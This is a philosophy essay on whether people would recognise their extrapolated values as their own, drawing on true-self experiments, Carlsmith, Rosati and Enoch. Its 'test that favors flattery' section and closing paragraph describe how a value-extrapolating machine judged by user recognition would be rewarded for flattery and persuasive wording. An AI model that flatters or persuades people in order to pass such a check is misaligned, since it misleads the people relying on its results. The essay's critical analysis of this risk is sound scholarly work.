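The true-self experiments suggest that a person who is told her extrapolated values will see them as her own if they look good by her present standards and disown them if they don't. If so, people will often disown extrapolated values that correct their moral mistakes, because the corrections will look wrong. Disowning a value is a milder reaction than the one premise 3 of the alienation objection describes, since a person can disown a value and still see some appeal in it. But if people rarely disowned their extrapolated values, premise 3 would rarely hold.

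### From strangers to one's own extrapolated values

Reaching this prediction from the existing studies takes six steps, and researchers have measured only the first few.

| Step | Measured or assumed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People credit a stranger's true self with good changes more than with bad ones | Measured | The true-self experiments and their replication |
| 2. "Good" means good by the observer's own standards | Measured, on a few political topics | Liberals and conservatives disagreed about the same changes |
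| 3. People judge changes in themselves the same way | Partly measured | Improvement disrupts one's own identity less than decline does |
| 4. People who trace a change to the true self also regard the new value as the person's own | Mostly assumed | One story, about Jim and racial equality |
| 5. People react the same way to a value they do not yet hold | Assumed | Their reluctance to take a pill for kindness is evidence against it |
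| 6. They also react the same way to changes far larger than any in the studies | Assumed | None |

Steps 1 and 2 have good support, but they concern differences of degree, since participants attributed even bad changes more to the true self than to the surface self. The experiments therefore support the claim that people would accept an unwelcome value as their own less readily than a welcome one, but not the stronger claim that they would disown it.

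The story of Mark, whose feelings about homosexuality conflict with his beliefs, is also hard to square with a simple rule. Faraci and Shoemaker report how many people placed only his feelings in his true self and how many placed both his feelings and his beliefs there:

| Participants | Mark's belief and feeling | Feelings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Thinks homosexuality is wrong, is attracted to men | 57% | 30% |
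| Liberals | Thinks homosexuality is fine, dislikes the thought of same-sex couples | 38% | 43% |
| Conservatives | Thinks homosexuality is wrong, is attracted to men | 26% | 42% |
| Conservatives | Thinks homosexuality is fine, dislikes the thought of same-sex couples | 68% | 20% |

The last two columns together show that 68 percent of conservatives counted Mark's attraction to men as part of his true self, and 81 percent of liberals counted his dislike of same-sex couples. Many of them presumably disapproved of the feeling they counted. Approval seems to have mattered more for his beliefs. Liberals and conservatives alike were more likely to include both belief and feeling when they shared the belief. A person would first encounter an extrapolated value as a conclusion stated in words, often without any feeling, so her approval should make a good deal of difference to whether she sees it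 as her own.

Step 3 is less secure than it looks. People gave nearly the same answers about imagined changes in themselves and in a stranger. However, Strohminger and colleagues cite research in which people thought that experiences best reflected their own true selves, while general dispositions best reflected other people's. Someone judging whether a new concern for animals reflects a stranger's true self might go by what the stranger now does. Judging whether the same concern reflects her own, she might look for the feeling and find that she doesn't have it yet. People can also think well of a stranger without changing how they live, whereas accepting a demanding value as their own means living up to it or feeling guilty. They may therefore be slower to recognize an extrapolated value as their own than to credit a stranger with one.

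Step 4 can fail too. A man may believe that he is selfish deep down without regarding selfishness as one of his values.

### Three people and the suffering of animals

Suppose three people's extrapolated values all give far more weight to animal suffering than their present values do. Elena eats meat but already feels uneasy about it. Paul has never thought much about animals and doesn't see why he should. Ruth thinks it is wrong to spend money and pity on animals while people go hungry.

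Elena will probably see the new value as her own, because it looks good to her and Strohminger and colleagues cite evidence that people see positive changes as discoveries of something that was there all along. She can also recognize the value in her unease. But she may be less comfortable once she hears how much weight "far more" means. If A+ would want her to spend most of her income on improving the lives of farmed fish, she might approve of caring more about the fish but think that degree of concern fanatical. The true-self experiments did not vary the size of an improvement. She may also see the value as her own without wanting to acquire it, since people who found an enhancement morally acceptable were no more willing to take it.

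Paul is harder to predict. The value looks neither good nor bad to him, and participants thought neutral changes reflected the true self even less than bad ones did. That suggests he would treat his new concern for animals as superficial. But the neutral stories were about things like switching computers, and this change would affect what he eats and how he spends his money. Rosati's expectation that some people would be indifferent fits Paul best. It gets some support from the finding that people have less desire to change the moral weaknesses they admit to than their other weaknesses. He probably wouldn't feel that the new value threatened his identity, because people think that changing what someone cares little about changes that person less. He has so few convictions on the subject that a friendly description of the value might easily sway him.

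Ruth will probably disown the change. Liberals and conservatives were both less inclined to attribute changes they opposed to the true self, and Ruth objects on moral grounds, not just because the change would be inconvenient. She also cares about the matter, so the change would seem deep to her. Still, conservatives did not reject the liberal changes outright. On average they leaned slightly toward attributing even these to the true self, though they probably welcomed some of them.

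If Ruth flinches whenever a truckload of pigs goes past, she might admit the pity is really hers and still deny that it is one of her values. An observer who loves animals might say she valued animals all along, much as observers leaned toward saying Jim valued racial equality. Ruth and the observer would then disagree about what she values, even if they agreed on everything she thinks and feels.

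### A test that favors flattery

Suppose a philosopher or a machine claims to have worked out Ruth's extrapolated values, and we accept the result only if Ruth recognizes it as hers. If people mostly recognize what they already approve of, this test will favor methods that flatter them.

Suppose researchers tell 100 people what they would think about animals with full information, which would confirm the present views of 60 and overturn those of the other 40. Suppose also that people accept 80 percent of results that agree with their present views as their own, and 30 percent of results that don't. With an accurate method, 48 people in the first group and 12 in the second will accept their results, or 60 in all. That number rises to 80 if the method just restates everyone's present view in better prose, even though 40 of the 100 results are then wrong. These numbers are invented, but more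 people will accept the flattering method's results whenever people accept agreeable results more often than disagreeable ones.

The test is circular because extrapolation is supposed to correct a person's present values, and the test uses those same values to judge the correction. Ruth's rejection may still indicate that the method misunderstood her, for instance by leaving out her concern for hungry people. But she would also reject an accurate result that exposed a mistake of hers, so her rejection alone can't show whether she or the method is wrong.

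Asking her extrapolated self instead has the opposite problem, because a process that changes someone's values can easily make them approve of the process too, as Carlsmith points out in *On the limits of idealized values*. A person brainwashed into wanting nothing but paper clips may believe he has finally discovered what matters. The experiments with altered questionnaires give this worry some support, since many people defended opinions that were the reverse of their own.

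The recognition test also makes it harder to answer a question that David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raised about theories that ground value in people's attitudes. If a person's attitudes determine what is valuable for her, why consult the attitudes she would have under ideal conditions rather than the ones she has? People who want to know the time trust someone who can see the clock clearly because she is more likely to get it right, and the time doesn't depend on what she thinks. A defender of ideal-advisor theory can't say that A+ is more likely to be right about what is good for A, because on that theory the wishes of A+ determine what is good for A. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a later reply to David Sobel, Enoch observes that philosophers with such theories rarely count all of people's actual responses and instead privilege some.

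If a defender lets Ruth veto the result, her actual attitudes decide the outcome and idealization achieves little. If he overrules her, he has to explain why her idealized attitudes count for more. He has a good explanation when idealization corrects a plain factual mistake. If Ruth thinks that all farmed hens spend their days outdoors, she isn't responding to the lives hens really lead, and correcting her serves concerns she already has.

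But idealizing processes usually add empathy, vivid imagination and calm to the facts. Carlsmith asks why calm judgments should count for more than heated ones if there is no independent truth for either to reveal. The choice could decide how much pigs matter to Ruth. They might matter more to her after an hour in a slaughterhouse, and less after an hour spent calmly comparing their suffering with human hunger.

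### Values that a person could never come to care about

Someone who accepts the alienation objection may reply that the recognition test does no harm, because the values it excludes have no claim on Ruth if nothing could make her care about them. This is close to premise 1 of the objection, and it is plausible for a value like making helium.

The reply still does not justify using immediate recognition as the test. Ruth may reject the value when she first hears it and still come to care about animals after learning how they live, spending time with some and listening to the arguments. To show that the value has no claim on her, one would have to show that she would not care about animals even after all of this.

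It also matters how someone comes to care. A drug or a gifted speaker might change what a person cares about, and the students who argued about busing changed their minds in both directions. If every method counts, the reply excludes very little, because almost anyone could come to care about almost anything. Counting only good methods requires someone to say which ones are good, and that is Enoch's question again.

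The reply is also more convincing about a person's own good than about what she owes to others. It would be strange if something were good for Ruth even though nothing could make it appeal to her, but it is less strange that she should stop hurting pigs even if nothing could make her care about them. The sensible knave's victims likewise have a complaint against him whether or not he cares. Much of the case for giving weight to animal suffering is about what people owe to animals. Ideal-advisor theory is about what is good for Ruth, so it could leave animal suffering to a separate theory of morality. Coherent extrapolated volition can't, because an AI that acted for humanity would have to treat animals one way or another.

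Whether a moral demand can leave a fully informed person cold is itself a matter of dispute. In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, Carlsmith compares three views:

- Moral facts do not depend on what people care about, and a person could understand them completely without caring. Ruth might be wrong to ignore pigs and never feel it.
- Moral facts do not depend on what people care about, but anyone who fully understood them would care. Carlsmith finds this view attractive but thinks it hard to explain how facts could change people's motives in this way.
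- What Ruth should do depends on what she would care about if she understood everything. The drawback is that someone who would still want to maximize pain after full reflection would be making no mistake.

Only the first view allows that a value could have a claim on Ruth even if full understanding would never lead her to care about it. On the second and third views, her wisest self would agree with what she should do, but her present self might not. Carlsmith gives the example of a prisoner in Hell who can't see why his punishment is just. On those views, the prisoner can at least expect that, if his punishment is just, he would agree to it once he understood why. This could give him a reason to defer to a judgment that isn't his own, but only if he trusts that someone has correctly worked out what he would agree to.

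### If people underestimate how much they will change

Ruth may insist that she could never come to care about pigs. If people generally underestimate how much their values will change, her present rejection is weaker evidence that she would reject the value later. We should discount it only slightly, because much of the reported underestimate may come from how researchers measured it. The values people care about most also seem to change least, so Ruth's prediction is probably more reliable than Paul's. And even if she changes more than she expects, she might become more opposed to spending money on animals.

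Even if Ruth knew for certain that she would come to care, she could still ask why the later Ruth should guide her now. Rosati begins her paper with choices such as the one between a secular and a religious life. Whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of what it offers. If a changed self's approval were enough to give that self authority over her, both possible selves would have authority, and they would give her opposite advice.

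*On the limits of idealized values* includes a similar case, in which an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. He knows exactly what he would think after reading it, but he can't infer from this whether the novel would enlighten or corrupt him. So even if the end of history illusion is real, it shows only that people are poor at foreseeing their later values, which doesn't give those values any authority.

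Rosati argues that the judgments of a fully informed self lack authority for the actual person. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, part of Rosati's argument is that full-information theories identify a person with their current motives. A person's ideals may conflict with those motives, so such theories handle the question of what kind of person to become badly. Beaulieu responds by treating personal ideals as part of a person's motives.

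If he is right, a changed self could have some authority over Elena because she already wants to become someone who takes animals seriously. Ruth has no such ideal, so a later self with the same concern for animals would not have this kind of authority over her. This sensibly explains why Elena and Ruth should respond differently to the same advice, but it makes the advice's authority depend on their present ideals, which can also be mistaken.

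An outside observer is no better placed to settle the matter, because although he has no pride invested in Ruth's present views, he is likely to think her true self shares his own values. Carlsmith would give none of these judges the final say. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought he could reject that self. He would have to decide how to respond to the fact that he would become such a person, as he would with any other fact.

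Carlsmith's answer seems right about owning a value, because nobody else can do that for Ruth. It is less satisfying when Ruth might be mistaken, because the freedom to dismiss any advisor she dislikes includes the freedom to dismiss the one who is right about how hens live.

Ruth's present reaction therefore settles whether she owns the value now, but not whether the value is good. Her later self may be worth hearing on that question, as someone who has seen more. How much weight her later judgment deserves depends on what changed her. Carlsmith discusses the idea that a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked equally well for any message. By that standard, a change caused by drugs or a hypnotic speaker is a worse guide than one caused by evidence about pigs. He notes that the standard is imperfect, because people would also have loved a different home town if they had grown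 up there, and few would call that brainwashing.

### When groups disagree about humanity's true values

Under coherent extrapolated volition, people would judge values attributed to humanity as well as to themselves. Suppose a machine reported that people everywhere would agree to end animal farming if they knew more and thought longer. People like Elena might see this as reflecting the values humanity truly had all along, while people like Ruth might see it as a distortion of them. Liberals and conservatives disagreed in a similar way about the true selves of strangers, and people also tend to treat a nation's good laws as its true essence. No study has examined what people believe about the true values of humanity as a whole, but it would be surprising if people with opposed moral views agreed about them.

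Each side could also keep its opinion of humanity. If people give others the benefit of the doubt, as Faraci and Shoemaker suggest, they can always blame a computed result on the programmers, who designed the procedure and chose the data. Ruth's side could do this, while Elena's side would have little reason to look for a flaw. If the result had instead been that humanity would come to care less about animals, the two sides would probably switch responses.

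Agreement among extrapolated values is therefore different from agreement among the people who hear about them. Everyone's extrapolated values might support ending animal farming while half the world now rejects the idea. Yudkowsky's proposal depends on the first kind of agreement, but whether people accepted the result peacefully would depend more on the second. Conflict would probably be milder over values that are already popular. Conservatives and liberals disagreed less about the set of changes that included becoming generous.

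Belief in good true selves might help opposing groups get along. Strohminger and colleagues cite early evidence that thinking about the true selves of people in another group reduces bias against them. But if each group assumes that the other shares its values deep down, the goodwill may not last once people learn from a machine that the other group's extrapolated values are quite different.

### Vast changes and announced ones

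Elena, Paul and Ruth all understand what the new value is, but they might not understand the result of a much longer process. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, which he thinks might need a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, where patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines, and can explain only that it is a bit like happiness. It warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake.

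Carlsmith can't tell whether the lights are good, so the prediction that people see what looks good to them as their own doesn't apply to him. His case also differs from Paul's, because Paul understands what he is indifferent to. Carlsmith might find an incomprehensible value repellent, boring or profound. The true-self experiments used changes that anyone could understand, so they give no reason to expect one of these reactions over the others.

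Breaking a vast change into small steps would make each step easier to judge, but a person would have to accept all of them. If she had a 90 percent chance of accepting each of ten steps, and her reactions were independent, she would have only about a 35 percent chance of accepting all ten.

Carlsmith describes his own trust fading over such a series. He readily trusts an imagined ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and see everything but is not much smarter than he is. He becomes less sure as the ghost copies itself, alters its mind and builds a civilization he can't understand. He eventually thinks deciding whether to follow it would be more like creating his values than discovering them.

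One way to avoid this is to extrapolate less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati might accept a theory that required the person to know only what she is capable of knowing. The changes would then be closer in size to those psychologists have studied, so the studies would be a better guide to people's reactions. But a limited advisor would also correct fewer mistakes. If Ruth is incapable of much empathy, an advisor with the same limitation might never appreciate what a pig's suffering is like.

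People might also accept new values less readily from a machine's report than after growing into them. Those who change gradually often misremember their old views, so they may not notice there is anything to resist. Someone reading a machine's report can compare her old values with the new ones, but she has had none of the experiences that were supposed to lead from one to the other. She can also blame the machine if she dislikes the result.

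However, a machine can also make a value easier to accept by describing it well, as the advertising taglines did for drugs. It could tell Ruth that she has always cared about the helpless, and that her extrapolated values only extend this concern to pigs. Ruth could feel the same recognition whether this was an accurate account of how her new values grow out of her old ones or only persuasive wording. If developers judged a machine by how often people recognized its results as their own, they would reward persuasive wording along with accuracy.
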